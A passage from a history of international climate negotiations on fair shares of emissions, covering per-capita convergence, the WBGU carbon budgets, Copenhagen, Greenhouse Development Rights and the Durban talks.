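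The protocol took effect in February 2005. That November its parties adopted the text as the UNFCCC's *Decision 2/CMP.1* (2005), with both phrases unchanged in the preamble. The United States, the largest emitter in Annex I, was not a party, so even the mild encouragement to narrow per-capita differences did not apply to it.

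## Per-capita carbon budgets and the Copenhagen summit, 2007–2009

Kyoto's targets ran only to 2012. In Bali in December 2007, governments agreed to negotiate what would follow and to finish in Copenhagen two years later. The Berlin Mandate had excluded new commitments for developing countries, but the Bali Action Plan put their actions on the agenda. By then, two heads of government had taken up the issue of emissions per person, which had mostly been a subject for environment ministries and campaigners.

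### What Singh promised and what Merkel proposed

In June 2007, on his way home from a summit of the G8 industrial powers at Heiligendamm, Germany, Indian prime minister Manmohan Singh promised that developing countries' emissions per person would "at no time" exceed those of developed countries. He also told reporters that he rejected climate targets imposed from outside. The source for both statements is a newspaper report that Achgut reprinted as *G8 can't impose climate targets on India* (2007).

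Angela Merkel, the German chancellor and host of the summit, presented her own version in Japan at the end of August, first in a speech in Tokyo (DW, *New Eco Blueprint*, 2007) and then in Kyoto. Emissions per person would rise in developing countries and fall in industrialised ones until they were equal (Oneindia, 2007). This was close to what India had proposed in 1991. Her office went further, explaining that a country's population would determine its maximum emissions and that every individual would be "entitled to emit the same volume of carbon dioxide" (Global Dashboard, *Angela Merkel proposes contraction and convergence*, 2007).

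Merkel repeated the idea throughout the autumn, sometimes in weaker terms. At the UN in September she said only that emissions per person would have to converge "in the long term". In Potsdam in October, according to a leaked American embassy cable published as Scoop's *Cablegate*, she again wanted to base allowances on population. In Berlin in November, in her *Rede von Bundeskanzlerin Dr. Angela Merkel auf der Jahreskonferenz* (2007), she argued that if human dignity is indivisible, people's claims on resources cannot depend on the continent they live on. She admitted that this was visionary, but she also made the practical argument that developing countries would never accept obligations on any other principle.

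Merkel also told the Berlin audience that the world emitted about 4 tonnes of carbon dioxide per person, Germany 11 and the United States 20, and that keeping warming to 2 °C would require an average of about 2 tonnes by the middle of the century. But she named no convergence date, and she probably did not expect Germans and Indians to have equal allowances by 2050. By 2009 the European Union's environment ministers also favoured gradual long-term convergence, but they did not set a date either.

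Her delegation said the Chinese officials she met before flying to Japan were sceptical. China had supported convergence in 1991, when its emissions were far below any likely common level. By 2008 it emitted 4.6 tonnes of fossil carbon dioxide per person, slightly more than the world average.

### A promise not to exceed

Singh's promise and Merkel's proposal sound alike, and Indian officials often paired the promise with a claim of equal rights. The Government of India's *National Action Plan on Climate Change* (2008) called for an "equal entitlement" to the atmosphere for everyone on earth, then repeated the promise in the next paragraph. Singh launched the plan with a speech, *Dr Manmohan Singh's address on National Action Plan on Climate Change*, in which he called long-term convergence the only equitable basis for a global agreement.

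India's promise to keep its emissions per person no higher than those of rich countries limited only India, and the limit depended on how much rich countries emitted. If they had all emitted as much per person as Germany, India's 1.2 billion people could have emitted about 13 billion tonnes a year, more than two-fifths of the 2008 world total. The promise wasn't tied to a ceiling on global emissions, so India could have kept it while the world warmed by 4 °C.

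Unlike an entitlement, it also gave India nothing to claim or sell. If rich countries had quickly cut their emissions to one tonne per person, India would have had to stay below one tonne too, even though rich countries would have emitted far more before reaching that level.

Singh seems to have meant it as a challenge, and Merkel understood it that way. In Berlin she pointed out that the faster industrialised countries cut, the sooner developing countries would have to act. Before Bali, according to *India's Negotiating Position on Climate Change* (Rajamani, 2007), the Indian government would commit to staying within the rich countries' level but refused any other commitment to limit emissions. Rajamani thought this position legitimate but unwise, because poor Indians would be among those worst hit by warming.

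### From yearly emissions to a budget

Merkel and Singh both talked about yearly emissions, but research published in 2009 gave more importance to the total carbon dioxide ever emitted. *Climate Change* (Kapur, Khosla and Mehta, 2009), an account of India's options before Copenhagen, noted growing support for limiting that total, because it largely determines how warm the world becomes.

Two countries can have the same yearly emissions per person in 2050 after emitting very different totals. Suppose a rich country's emissions fall steadily from 12 tonnes per person to 2 over 40 years, while a poor country's rise steadily from 1 tonne to 2. The rich country emits 280 tonnes per person in total and the poor one 60. If the rich country waits 20 years before starting to cut but still reaches 2 tonnes on time, it emits 380. Under a cumulative rule, each person gets the same amount for the whole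 period, so a country that uses more early on has less left for later.

Merkel's scientific advisers turned this into a treaty proposal. The German Advisory Council on Global Change, known by its German initials WBGU, had recommended contraction and convergence in 2003. In July 2009 it completed WBGU's *Solving the climate dilemma*, which asked governments to adopt national carbon budgets "on a legally binding basis". Its method leaves them four things to negotiate: the start year, the end year, the acceptable risk of passing 2 °C and the population year. With 2050 as the end year, WBGU calculated the budgets it preferred as follows:

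1. *Global budget.* For a two-in-three chance of staying below 2 °C, people could emit 1,160 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide between 2000 and 2050. They had already emitted about 350 billion, and WBGU set aside 60 billion for deforestation and other changes in land use. That left 750 billion tonnes from fossil fuels.
2. *Start year.* The count began in 2010, so earlier emissions did not reduce anyone's share.
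3. *Population year.* WBGU used 2010 populations for the entire period.
4. *National share.* Each country received the global budget multiplied by its share of world population. This came to about 110 tonnes per person, or 2.7 tonnes a year.
5. *Years left.* Dividing the national budget by emissions in 2008 showed how long it would last if nothing changed.

| | United States | Germany | China | India |
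|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of world population, 2010 | 4.6% | 1.2% | 20% | 18% |
| Budget for 2010–2050 (billion tonnes) | 35 | 9 | 148 | 133 |
| Emissions in 2008 (billion tonnes) | 6.1 | 0.91 | 6.2 | 1.5 |
| Years left at the 2008 rate | 6 | 10 | 24 | 88 |

At constant emissions, the world as a whole would have used up its budget in 25 years. A budget lasts about twice as long if emissions fall in a straight line to zero, so even with a steady decline the United States would have had to stop burning fossil fuels within 11 years. WBGU did not expect that to happen, and it proposed unrestricted trading and a world climate bank, which would check each country's plan and run the market. In its example, high-emitting countries bought 122 billion tonnes of allowances, a middle group that included China bought 41 billion, and poorer countries sold 163 billion. At $20 a tonne, a price chosen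 here only for illustration, the sales would have been worth about $80 billion a year.

Equal per-capita shares would now have benefited India but constrained China. India was using less than half of its average yearly allowance and could have sold the unused part for decades. China was emitting 6.2 billion tonnes a year against an average allowance of 3.6 billion. If its emissions kept rising until 2020, it would have had to cut them almost to zero by 2050 or buy permits.

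Even the chance of success that WBGU accepted was low. WBGU remarked that people would find such odds completely unacceptable in road safety. A safer budget would have been smaller and run out sooner for everyone.

### What the start year changes

WBGU also calculated budgets starting from 1990, the year of the first report by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, after which no government could claim not to know about the problem. On this basis, the United States was entitled to 52 billion tonnes for 1990–2050 but had already emitted 108 billion, so its remaining budget was minus 56 billion. Germany's was slightly below zero. China had 164 billion tonnes left and India 156 billion.

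The two sets of budgets differ in more than the start year, because the 1990 version also uses 1990 populations and a three-in-four chance of staying below 2 °C. To isolate the effect of the start year for the United States, we can keep the 750 billion tonnes for the future and the 2010 populations, and add the 500 billion tonnes that the world emitted between 1990 and 2009. The American share of the resulting 1,250 billion tonnes is 4.6 per cent, or about 57 billion. Subtracting the 108 billion already emitted leaves about minus 50 billion. Moving the start back 20 years therefore changes the American budget from plus 35 billion tonnes to minus 50 billion, which accounts for most of the difference between WBGU's two figures.

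In general, moving the start back changes a country's remaining budget by:

(share of population × world emissions in the added years) − the country's own emissions in those years

This explains why researchers in China and India went back much further. Pan Jiahua and Chen Ying of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences proposed a budget for 1900 to 2050, and so did Ding Zhongli's group at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, which found that most rich countries had already used up their shares. In 2010 Tejal Kanitkar, T. Jayaraman and colleagues at the Tata Institute of Social Sciences in Mumbai started their count in 1850. China and India emitted much less than their share of population in most of the added years, so starting earlier enlarged their remaining budgets. China had more reason than India to want an early start date, because it could no longer gain from a rule that counted only current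 emissions.

The choice of population year can have the opposite effect. India had about 16 per cent of the world's people in 1990 and 18 per cent in 2010. By using 1990 populations in its backdated version, WBGU reduced India's budget by roughly 20 billion tonnes, or about 13 years of Indian emissions at the 2008 rate.

Early start dates also create claims that can't all be met. If some countries' budgets are negative, the other countries' budgets add up to more than the carbon that remains. In WBGU's 1990 version, the excess is at least 57 billion tonnes. The United States would have had to buy 56 billion tonnes of allowances before it was entitled to emit anything, and then more for each further year of emissions. WBGU judged this version politically too difficult and preferred to start in 2010, with separate payments for the emissions of the previous two decades. Greenhouse Development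 Rights avoided negative budgets by sharing out the work of cutting emissions instead of the remaining carbon.

### What India and China took into the talks

India made its case in a series of submissions, which its Ministry of Environment and Forests collected in *Climate Change Negotiations* (2009). In the explanatory part, India wrote that every human being had an equal right to the atmosphere and that countries should share the burden through convergence of per-capita emissions, with an adjustment for rich countries' past emissions. It also included Singh's promise there.

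The treaty wording India suggested for this part of the agreement was much vaguer, though India had been more specific in 1991. It called for deep cuts in global emissions "based on an equitable allocation of the global atmospheric resource", without mentioning population, convergence or a date. A government that wanted to allocate by income or past emissions could have signed it.

India was far more exact about rich countries' targets. It wanted them to cut emissions to at least 40 per cent below 1990 levels by 2020. China asked for the same figure, and in 2009 the two countries formally proposed it with 35 other developing countries. China cited rich countries' high emissions per person as a reason for the cuts. Both governments insisted that developing countries' measures should depend on money and technology from abroad.

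In July, leaders of 17 large economies, including India and China, recognised the scientific view that warming should not exceed 2 °C. Indian critics saw that a temperature limit implied a limit on total emissions, and so eventually on India's. Deccan Herald reported that Singh told parliament this interpretation was misleading and the wording was necessarily general. G8 members also supported halving world emissions by 2050, with an 80 per cent cut for developed countries, but China and India would not agree to a global figure.

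Kapur and colleagues thought India was better at defending moral entitlements than at bargaining. Bargaining means accepting an imperfect deal rather than letting the talks fail over a principle. They warned that India would have to decide what it would settle for if China and the United States reached their own agreement.

### The leaders' text

On the second day of the Copenhagen conference, the Guardian published a draft that the Danish hosts had shown to a few governments. It contained the same two targets, halving world emissions by 2050 and cutting rich countries' emissions by 80 per cent. According to the newspaper, developing countries' analysts calculated that the draft would let rich countries emit 2.67 tonnes per person in 2050 and poor ones only 1.44.

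The draft's targets for the world and for rich countries together determined how much developing countries could emit, so it did not need to state a number for them. Suppose rich and poor countries, as groups, each emit 50 units. If the world total falls to 50 and the rich countries' part falls to 10, the poor countries are left with 40. They have to cut their emissions by a fifth, although they have most of the world's people and most of its population growth.

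The same figures came up again on the last scheduled day, 18 December, when about 25 leaders and senior officials tried to write an agreement themselves. Der Spiegel later published extracts from a recording of the meeting. He Yafei, a deputy foreign minister standing in for China's prime minister, Wen Jiabao, said China could not accept the 50 per cent target. Merkel answered that even if developed countries emitted nothing, developing countries would have to cut emissions to keep warming below two degrees. Nicolas Sarkozy, the French president, accused China of hypocrisy. He Yafei replied that industrialised countries had produced most of the emissions over the past 200 years. India also opposed including a global figure in the agreement.

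Mark Lynas, who was in the room as an adviser to the Maldives, wrote in the Guardian that China then insisted on removing the rich countries' 80 per cent target as well. Merkel demanded to know why rich countries could not even mention their own targets. With a 2 °C limit and an 80 per cent cut in the text, anyone could have subtracted the rich countries' share and estimated how much all other countries could emit, which may explain why China wanted the target removed.

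Lynas thought China wanted a weak agreement so that nobody could ask more of it later. Martin Khor, who directed the South Centre, a research organisation of developing countries, replied that the two targets would have locked in an unfair division of the remaining budget. Khor was right about the division, and his objection was a substantial one for India. India's emissions could still have grown under Merkel's 2 tonnes per person, but the Danish draft's average for developing countries would have left them little room to grow.

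It explains less of China's position. An equal share of 2 tonnes would have required China to cut its emissions per person by more than half. China could therefore have lost from a global target even if governments had divided it by population, unless they also counted past emissions. Merkel had argued for equal claims in 2007, but the targets she defended in Copenhagen would have left rich countries with larger allowances per person than poor ones in 2050.

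### A table for each country to fill in

With no agreed total, the leaders had nothing to divide. They did have a collection of national offers. Australia and the United States had both suggested in the spring of 2009 that countries could list their own commitments in schedules attached to an agreement, and most large emitters announced figures in the weeks before the summit:

| Country | Offer for 2020 |
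|---|---|
| United States | About 17% below 2005 emissions |
| European Union | 20% below 1990 emissions, or 30% if others did enough |
| China | 40–45% less carbon dioxide per unit of economic output than in 2005 |
| India | 20–25% less emissions per unit of economic output than in 2005, excluding agriculture |

None of these offers was based on population. The American figure matched a bill that the House of Representatives had passed in June. China's offer allowed its emissions to grow with its economy. If the economy had grown by 8 per cent a year from 2005 to 2020, emissions could have risen by 75 to 90 per cent.

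Barack Obama settled the last disputed points that evening with Wen, Singh and the presidents of Brazil and South Africa. They argued mainly about how other countries could check developing countries' actions. The resulting Copenhagen Accord recognised the 2 °C limit, mentioned equity twice and called for emissions to peak "as soon as possible". It set no long-term emissions target for the world or for rich countries, and did not mention emissions per person.

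The Copenhagen Accord's two appendices were blank tables. Industrialised countries were to enter an emissions target for 2020 and a base year by 31 January 2010, and developing countries were to list the actions they intended to take. Each government chose its own entry, and India wrote in its letter that its actions were voluntary and would not be legally binding. After six countries objected in the closing session, the conference "took note" of the Accord instead of adopting it. More than 140 states later associated themselves with it.

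## Greenhouse Development Rights

Governments could offer whatever they liked in the Copenhagen Accord's tables because they had agreed on no standard for a fair offer. Four researchers had proposed one in November 2007: Paul Baer and Tom Athanasiou of EcoEquity, an American advocacy group, and Sivan Kartha and Eric Kemp-Benedict of the Stockholm Environment Institute. Their framework, Greenhouse Development Rights, divides the cost of dealing with climate change among everyone above a certain income, wherever they live. A country's share is the sum of its residents' shares. The framework counts individuals, as per-capita entitlements do, but it does not give them equal shares of the world's emissions.

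### From sharing emissions to sharing costs

Baer, Athanasiou and colleagues (2008) write in the second edition of *The Greenhouse Development Rights Framework* that they used to support contraction and convergence. Their project grew out of the failure of "Per Capita Plus", an earlier effort to adapt equal emission rights to countries' different circumstances.

They changed their minds mainly because so little of the carbon budget was left. They wanted world emissions to peak in 2013 and fall to 80 per cent below 1990 levels by 2050, and even that path carried a 14 to 32 per cent risk of passing 2 °C. Even if the Annex I countries cut their emissions by 90 per cent over the same period, developing countries' emissions would have to peak before 2020 and then fall by nearly 6 per cent a year, while most of their people were still poor. The four argued that an equal share of such a small budget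 would not be enough for a poor country to develop on.

They also faulted contraction and convergence for ignoring the wealth that rich countries had built up while emitting freely, and for overlooking differences between countries with similar emissions. Russia, for example, had high emissions per person but was fairly poor. They thought the strongest opposition to per-capita rights now came from developing countries with relatively high emissions, including China.

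The argument about the small budget works better for China than for India. A tighter budget hurts a country that has to buy permits. Under equal shares, India would have had spare permits to sell, and a tighter budget could have helped it by making each one more valuable.

*Greenhouse Development Rights* (2009), a journal article on the proposal, raises another objection to equal emission rights, which is that they ignore inequality within countries. It objects to placing all the duties on industrialised countries for the same reason. Baer and his three colleagues had Indian officials in mind as well as American ones. Officials in New Delhi held that India met its obligations as long as its emissions per person stayed below those of rich countries, much as Manmohan Singh had promised in 2007. Baer and his colleagues replied that this let India's rich hide behind India's poor.

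### The calculation

The 2008 edition calculates a country's obligation in five steps.

1. It sets a development threshold, an income below which nobody has to contribute. The economist Lant Pritchett had found that people typically reach basic standards of health and schooling at about $16 a day, or $6,000 a year. Baer and colleagues added a quarter to get $7,500. These are purchasing-power dollars, which allow for lower prices in poorer countries.
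2. It adds up all the income that a country's residents have above the threshold. Someone who earns $10,000 adds $2,500, and someone who earns $5,000 adds nothing. The total is the country's capacity.
3. It takes the country's carbon dioxide emissions from fossil fuels since 1990 and leaves out those linked to income below the threshold. The remainder is the country's responsibility. This step assumes that, within each country, emissions are proportional to income.
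4. It turns both figures into shares of the world total and combines them in a Responsibility and Capacity Index, RCI = *a*R + *b*C. The weights *a* and *b* add up to 1, and Baer and colleagues set both at 0.5.
5. It multiplies the index by the gap between the emissions that the world is heading for and those on a safe path. The result is the country's share of the cuts.

A government could pay this share into an international fund, which would also cover adaptation to climate change. Or it could receive tradable permits, in which case its allocation would be:

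allocation = the country's expected emissions − RCI × (the world's expected emissions − the world's safe emissions)

The expected emissions are slightly lower than business as usual because they assume some cuts that save money, such as replacing wasteful equipment. Annex I countries have to make all of these cuts at their own expense before the calculation starts. Developing countries have to make only half, because they often lack the finance or the institutions, and the other half is added to the gap that all countries share.

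The index resembled an approach that Kirk Smith and two colleagues had published in 1993, and the Greenhouse Development Rights website credits Smith.

### Two countries with the same average income

Suppose two countries, Corvia and Dorn, each have 100 million people and an average income of $10,000. Everyone in Corvia earns $10,000. In Dorn, 80 million people earn $1,250 and 20 million earn $45,000. Corvia runs on coal and emits 600 million tonnes of carbon dioxide a year, while Dorn emits 200 million. Both have emitted at these rates for 20 years, since 1990, and will continue unless they act. To stay on a safe path, they can emit only 400 million tonnes a year between them, so they have to cut their combined annual emissions by 400 million tonnes.

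| | Corvia | Dorn |
|---|---|---|
| Income above the threshold | 100 million × $2,500 = $250 billion | 20 million × $37,500 = $750 billion |
| Share of capacity | 25% | 75% |
| Emissions since 1990 | 12 billion tonnes | 4 billion tonnes |
| Emissions that count | 25% of 12 billion = 3 billion | 75% of 4 billion = 3 billion |
| Share of responsibility | 50% | 50% |
| Index | 37.5% | 62.5% |
| Share of the cut (million tonnes a year) | 150 | 250 |
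| Allocation (million tonnes a year) | 450 | −50 |

Equal per-capita entitlements would give each country 200 million tonnes. Under Greenhouse Development Rights, Corvia gets 450 million tonnes and Dorn gets minus 50 million, so even if Dorn stopped emitting altogether, it would still have to pay for 50 million tonnes of cuts in Corvia. Dorn emits a third as much as Corvia and has the same average income, but its residents have three times as much income above the threshold.

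Baer and colleagues use a more extreme pair of countries, Fairland and Unfairland, both with an average income of $5,000. Everyone in Fairland earns the average, so the country has no capacity. In Unfairland, 1 per cent of people earn $401,000 each and the rest earn $1,000, and nearly four-fifths of the national income counts as capacity. If Unfairland's rich gave some money to the poor, the country's capacity would fall, so the framework gives unequal countries a mild incentive to redistribute.

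### The published shares and why some allocations fall below zero

Baer and colleagues applied the method to 195 countries, using projections of income and emissions. All the figures in this table are percentages of the world total:

| | Population, 2010 | Capacity, 2010 | Responsibility, 2010 | Index, 2010 | Index, 2020 | Index, 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 4.5 | 29.7 | 36.4 | 33.1 | 29.1 | 25.5 |
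| European Union | 7.3 | 28.8 | 22.6 | 25.7 | 22.9 | 19.6 |
| China | 19.7 | 5.8 | 5.2 | 5.5 | 10.4 | 15.2 |
| India | 17.2 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 1.2 | 2.3 |

India's share is tiny because only about 6 per cent of Indians earned more than the threshold. That is about as many people as in Britain or France, but their combined income above the threshold was less than a sixth as large. China's share nearly triples in 20 years because large numbers of Chinese people cross the threshold in the projections.

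Baer (2012), in *The greenhouse development rights framework for global burden sharing*, notes that every country has some wealthy people and therefore some obligation, so the framework needs no Annex I. In the 2008 ranking by average obligation per person above the threshold, 17 of the top 40 countries were outside Annex I. The average was $933 a year in Singapore and $436 in Saudi Arabia, compared with $225 in Russia and $88 in Ukraine, both in Annex I.

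The obligations of the richest countries would soon exceed their emissions. In 2020 the world would have to emit 3,700 million tonnes of carbon less than expected, and the American share of that cut would be about 1,080 million. American emissions were expected to reach 1,640 million tonnes, so the country's allocation would be 560 million, about 60 per cent below the 1990 level. By 2030 the required global cut would be 8,000 million tonnes. The American share of the index would have fallen to 25.5 per cent, but its obligation would be about 2,040 million tonnes, more than the country was expected to emit, so its allocation would be negative. The European Union's allocation would drop below zero around 2022.

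Under Greenhouse Development Rights, the United States owes cuts larger than its total emissions because it has such a large share of the world's spare income and past emissions. The German advisory council also gave the country a negative budget, but only because of past overuse. Under contraction and convergence, no allocation can be negative.

A country with a negative allocation has to pay for cuts elsewhere. Even if the United States had cut its own emissions fast enough to reach 90 per cent below 1990 levels by 2050, it would have had to fund about 500 million tonnes of cuts abroad in 2020. China could have met its own obligation of 380 million tonnes at home, while other countries paid for another 350 million tonnes of cuts there. Baer and colleagues worried that rich countries might buy nearly all their cuts abroad, and suggested requiring them to reduce their own emissions at least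 as fast as global emissions fell.

### How much the results depend on the settings

The choice of threshold matters most for countries where many people earn slightly more than the threshold. Baer and colleagues used $9,000 in the first edition. At that level, Corvia's index falls from 37.5 per cent to about 21 per cent, because only $1,000 of each person's income counts instead of $2,500. Dorn's rich earn so much that the change hardly affects them, and Dorn pays the share that Corvia no longer pays.

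For most of the large emitters, the weights make less difference. If only capacity counted, the United States and the European Union would have almost equal shares, at 29.7 and 28.8 per cent. If only responsibility counted, the American share would be 36.4 per cent and the European share 22.6. China's share would be between 5 and 6 per cent either way. The share of South Africa, which burns a lot of coal, would rise from 0.6 per cent on capacity alone to 1.3 per cent on responsibility alone.

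Baer and colleagues accept that all these settings are open to negotiation, including the start year. An earlier start would shift more of the cost to industrialised countries. They maintain that under any reasonable choice, the United States would have the largest obligation and the poorest countries almost none. Their figures support this. But governments at Kyoto had fought over a single percentage point, and settings that could move a country's share by several points would give them plenty to argue about.

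The baseline is a more serious weakness. A country's allocation starts from its own expected emissions, so a government gains by forecasting high ones. If China's forecast for 2020 rises by 100 tonnes, the world's gap also rises by 100 tonnes, but China has to cover only about 10 of them, so its allocation rises by about 90. India's allocation, with an index of 1.2 per cent, would rise by almost 99 tonnes for the same change in its own forecast.

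Baer and colleagues expected governments to game the forecasts of their own emissions. They replied that this happens in essentially all effort-sharing proposals, and that publishing the forecasts would at least let other governments challenge them. That is true of effort-sharing proposals, but a per-capita entitlement requires only a population figure and a world total, not a forecast of a country's emissions. Baer and colleagues lost this advantage, one of the best practical features of the per-capita rule, when they gave up equal shares.

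The income data are also rough. Baer and colleagues estimated each country's income distribution from its average income and its Gini coefficient, a standard measure of inequality. They admit that the resulting curve is less accurate for the very rich and the very poor. China's share was 7 per cent in the first edition and 5.5 per cent for 2010 in the second. The formula and the threshold had changed between editions, but the World Bank had also sharply lowered its estimates of the size of many developing economies. Such revisions would have changed a treaty obligation worth tens of billions of dollars.

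*The Greenhouse Development Rights Framework* argues that leaving inequality out is worse than estimating it. A national average is also an estimate, and it treats a country with a few million rich people as if it had none.

### Payments and sovereignty

If climate action cost 1 per cent of the world's income in 2020, the United States would have owed about $275 billion, or 1.5 per cent of its income. The European Union would have owed $216 billion, China $98 billion and India $11 billion. These sums include domestic spending. If governments had passed the costs on in proportion to each person's index, an American earning $60,000 would have paid $921 a year, and a Swede with the same income $414, because Sweden had emitted less.

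Baer and colleagues thought this affordable. The 15 largest military spenders put just over 2 per cent of the world's income into their armed forces. In a rich economy growing at 2 per cent a year, spending 2 per cent of its income would delay the doubling of incomes by only a year. But the 1 per cent figure may be too low, because it came from studies of less ambitious climate targets, and Baer and colleagues added that adaptation alone could cost that much.

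The four argued that voters in rich countries would never agree to pay while rich Indians and Chinese paid nothing, and that the framework removed this excuse. The Byrd–Hagel resolution gives them some support, since it demanded commitments from developing countries. But it also ruled out any agreement that would seriously harm the American economy, and senators would surely have counted hundreds of billions of dollars a year as serious harm.

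Governments could also object that a treaty should not take into account how income is distributed within their borders. Baer and colleagues deny that this infringes sovereignty. The treaty would set one obligation for each state, and the state would decide how to meet it. Other governments would use the income figures only to calculate that obligation.

But if states are free to raise the money as they like, a government can meet its obligation with a tax on cooking fuel, and people below the threshold end up paying after all. Baer and colleagues say this would be "sharply contrary to the spirit" of the framework, but a treaty that respects sovereignty in their sense could not prevent it. Agarwal and Narain's permits had the same problem, because governments would have held those too. Countries paying for cuts abroad would also want to check the results, and India had worked hard in 1992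 to keep other governments from reviewing its policies.

### One billion high emitters

Chakravarty and colleagues' individual emissions cap, discussed earlier as an alternative to contraction and convergence, also accounts for differences within countries. In their 2009 paper, which became known for the phrase "one billion high emitters", they calculated that cutting the carbon dioxide emissions projected for 2030 by 13 billion tonnes would require a cap of about 11 tonnes per person. About 1.13 billion people would exceed the cap, spread roughly evenly over the United States, the other industrialised countries, China, and the rest of the developing world.

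Both proposals estimate individual emissions from income, and neither gives everyone an equal share. Someone below the cap is allowed their expected emissions and gets no spare permits to sell. Chakravarty and colleagues look only at how much people emit, but under Greenhouse Development Rights, what people can afford and what their country has emitted since 1990 also count.

Corvia and Dorn show how much this matters. Everyone in Corvia emits 6 tonnes. In Dorn the rich emit 9 tonnes each and the poor a quarter of a tonne. To bring the two countries down to 400 million tonnes, the cap has to be about 3.2 tonnes:

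| Rule | Corvia's allocation (million tonnes a year) | Dorn's allocation (million tonnes a year) |
|---|---|---|
| Equal shares | 200 | 200 |
| Individual cap | 317 | 83 |
| Greenhouse Development Rights | 450 | −50 |

Under the cap, Corvia has to make most of the cuts, although nobody there earns more than $10,000. A rich person in a country with clean electricity might owe nothing. But the cap can never produce a negative allocation, so rich countries would pay much less. It also requires no agreement about past emissions or how to weigh them against income.

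### From allocating duties to judging pledges

Baer and colleagues did not expect Copenhagen to adopt their formula. They called ending the Annex I division "politically impossible" for the time being and proposed a few years of building trust first, ending by about 2015. During that time, rich countries would take on binding targets and offer large-scale finance, while developing countries acted voluntarily. The formula would meanwhile serve as a "reference framework" for comparing what countries offered.

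Around the time of the Copenhagen conference, the United States offered to cut its emissions to 17 per cent below their 2005 level by 2020. Its emissions were expected to reach 1,640 million tonnes of carbon in 2020, close to the 2005 level, so the offer amounted to a cut of roughly 280 million tonnes. The formula assigned the country a cut of 1,080 million tonnes. By this measure, the United States was offering about a quarter of its share.

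The yardstick outlasted the plan for a treaty. The project became the Climate Equity Reference Project, and its index is now the basis of an online calculator and a scorecard for national pledges. Users choose their own settings, within limits broad enough to include some that the project considers arguably inconsistent with the climate convention's principles. According to the website, the aim is no longer a single "correct" set of obligations. (African governments took up the term when they proposed an equity reference framework in the UN talks.)

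This makes the tool more useful to people who disagree about fairness, but it also makes its results easier to dismiss. A government that dislikes its score can change the start year or the threshold and cite the new score instead.

Campaigners use fair shares with fewer reservations. The Civil Society Equity Review, a coalition of social movements, trade unions, and environmental, development and faith groups, has regularly compared countries' pledges with their fair shares. Its *New Report Shows Developed Countries Not Doing Their Fair Share* (2023) announced a comparison that included fair shares of emission cuts for 2035. *Fair Shares, Finance, Transformation* (2024) blamed rich countries above all for failing to provide climate finance, and argued that there was plenty of money for the transition. *Inequity, Inequality, Inaction* (2025) assessed the latest round of pledges and examined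 fair shares within countries as well as between them.

PBL, the Dutch government's environmental assessment agency, tested the same round of pledges against several allocation rules. Its report *The new NDCs for 2035* (2026) found only five pledges in line with any of the allocations for 1.5 °C. Almost all the pledges met at least one of the allocations for staying below 2 °C, so nearly every government could cite a fairness rule that its pledge satisfied at that level.

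## From Durban to the Paris Agreement's national pledges

The Copenhagen Accord let each government choose its own offer, but it was not a treaty. Two years later, in Durban, governments argued over whether to negotiate one. The European Union would take on a second round of Kyoto targets only if every country agreed to negotiate a legal agreement for the years after 2020. Developing countries badly wanted the second round, so they accepted the talks. The resulting mandate, the Durban Platform of December 2011, called for an agreement "applicable to all Parties" by 2015. It did not mention equity or common but differentiated responsibilities, although earlier such decisions usually had.

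### What the United States refused in Durban

Several participants said they had heard Todd Stern, the chief American negotiator, tell other delegates, "If equity's in, we're out." A reporter asked him about it two days after the conference, at a briefing transcribed in Scoop's *United Nations Climate Change Conference in Durban* (2011). Stern did not remember his exact words, but he said he "might have" said that and "that's certainly the idea".

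He did not object to the word itself, which is in the 1992 convention and which he took to mean fairness to all parties. But he expected other governments to read it as preserving what he called the firewall between developed and developing countries. The United States mainly wanted to put all the large economies under the same legal system.

That reason does not count against a per-capita rule, which would apply to every country, but the rule's likely cost does. In 2012, the average American emitted 16.3 tonnes of carbon dioxide and the average Indian 1.7, according to Millennium Post's *Walking the talk on equity*.

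Meena Raman's *Major clash of paradigms in launch of new climate talks* describes the last night of the Durban conference. The draft mandate offered three possible results: a protocol, another legal instrument or a "legal outcome". Connie Hedegaard, the EU's climate commissioner, wanted to delete the third because it left doubt about whether countries would be bound. India's environment minister, Jayanthi Natarajan, replied that she could not sign a blank cheque on behalf of 1.2 billion people whose emissions per person were so low. Grenada, speaking for the small island states, feared an agreement without limits on emissions and said of the countries that wanted room to grow that if "they develop we die".

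At about half past three in the morning, the conference president suspended the session and the main negotiators gathered on the floor. One witness told Raman that India offered to drop "legal outcome" if the text named equity and differentiated responsibilities. The EU was willing, but Stern said it would "never fly". The witness is anonymous, but the story fits Stern's own account. The negotiators settled on "an agreed outcome with legal force". (Stern credits that phrase mostly to his lawyer, Sue Biniaz, and Raman credits it to Brazil's chief negotiator.)

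Natarajan had cited India's low emissions per person as a reason not to accept a duty before she knew its terms. She did not propose a formula, so the fight at Durban was more about whether the old division of countries would survive than about how to share emissions.

Several lawyers thought the missing words mattered little, because an agreement "under the Convention" had to be consistent with the convention's principles. Raman reports in *Durban Platform work to be guided by principles of the Convention* that governments meeting in Doha a year later accepted that those principles would guide the talks. India, China and others had wanted the decision to name equity, but developed countries led by the United States had again resisted. Stern later softened his tone. A commentary from Brookings, a Washington research institute, quotes him as saying of equity, "let's have that discussion".

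### The Equity Reference Framework

By 2013 most governments expected countries to write their own pledges, but they disagreed about whether anyone should check the pledges before they became final. Xolisa Ngwadla, of South Africa's Council for Scientific and Industrial Research, had suggested checking them with a non-binding assessment of each country's fair effort. On the *Greenhouse Development Rights* website, he describes combining this assessment with binding commitments that countries propose for themselves.

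The African Group (2013) made this a formal proposal that October, in three steps:

1. Governments would determine the total effort needed to meet the temperature goal, including adaptation and finance.
2. They would estimate a fair range for each country from its historical responsibility, current capability and development needs.
3. An international process would compare each country's initial pledge with both results before the pledge became final.

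The African Group left the choice of indicators open. Ngwadla and Rajamani (2014), in *Operationalising an equity reference framework in the climate change regime*, tried out nine of them:

| Dimension | Sample indicators |
|---|---|
| Historical responsibility | Emissions per person, 1990–2010; total emissions since 1960; total emissions since 1990 |
| Current capability | Income per person, 1980–2010; income per person, 1990–2010; investment as a share of the economy |
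| Development needs | The UN's Human Development Index; the same index without income; access to electricity |

For each indicator, they expressed each country's figure as a percentage of the total for all countries. They then took the median for each dimension and weighted the three dimensions equally. On historical responsibility, the United States' score was 1.8 times the European Union's and 2.2 times China's.

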